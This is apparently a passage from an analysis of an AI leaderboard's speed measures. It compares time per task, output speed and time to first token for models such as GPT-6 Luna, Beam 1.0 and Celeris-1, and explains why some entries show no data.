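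GPT-6 Luna had the shortest time per task in the November snapshot, followed by GPT-6.1 Terra, both at their low reasoning settings. On 4 November they ran at 115 and 91 tokens per second, about a third and a quarter of Beam 1.0's speed, but Beam 1.0 took longer per task, at 1.9 minutes.

The difference comes from the number of tokens. At 347 tokens per second, a model can write about 40,000 tokens in 1.9 minutes. Luna led the list, so it took no longer than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's 1.6 minutes. At 115 tokens per second, it could have written at most about 11,000 tokens in that time. These figures combine readings from different weeks, but the gap is too large to depend on the exact speeds.

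Time per task does not measure how well a model did the task. Liquid AI's LFM3-VL-2B, a very small model, took 2.0 minutes per task and scored 2 on the index, while Beam 1.0 took about as long and scored 18. GPT-6.1 Terra at low was quicker than Beam and scored 29.

On 2 December, Celeris-1's page showed "No data available" for both time and cost per task. The calculation depends on how many tokens a model used on the index's tasks, and Celeris-1 has no score for the current version, so the missing test results are the most likely reason. Mercury 2 and Mercury 2.5 have no entry either.

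If Celeris-1 needed as many tokens as Beam 1.0, it would finish a task in about 53 seconds at 743 tokens per second. It would probably need fewer tokens, because it doesn't reason before answering. But it scored zero on most of the long tasks it has attempted, so its time per task would mostly measure failed attempts.

On 23 November, Celeris-1 ranked third on the leaderboard's other speed measure, the wait for the first answer token. It took 0.69 seconds, behind Cohere's Tiny Aya Global at 0.19 and Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal at 0.44. Tiny Aya accepts only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so its average excludes the 10,000- and 100,000-token prompts that are included in Celeris-1's.
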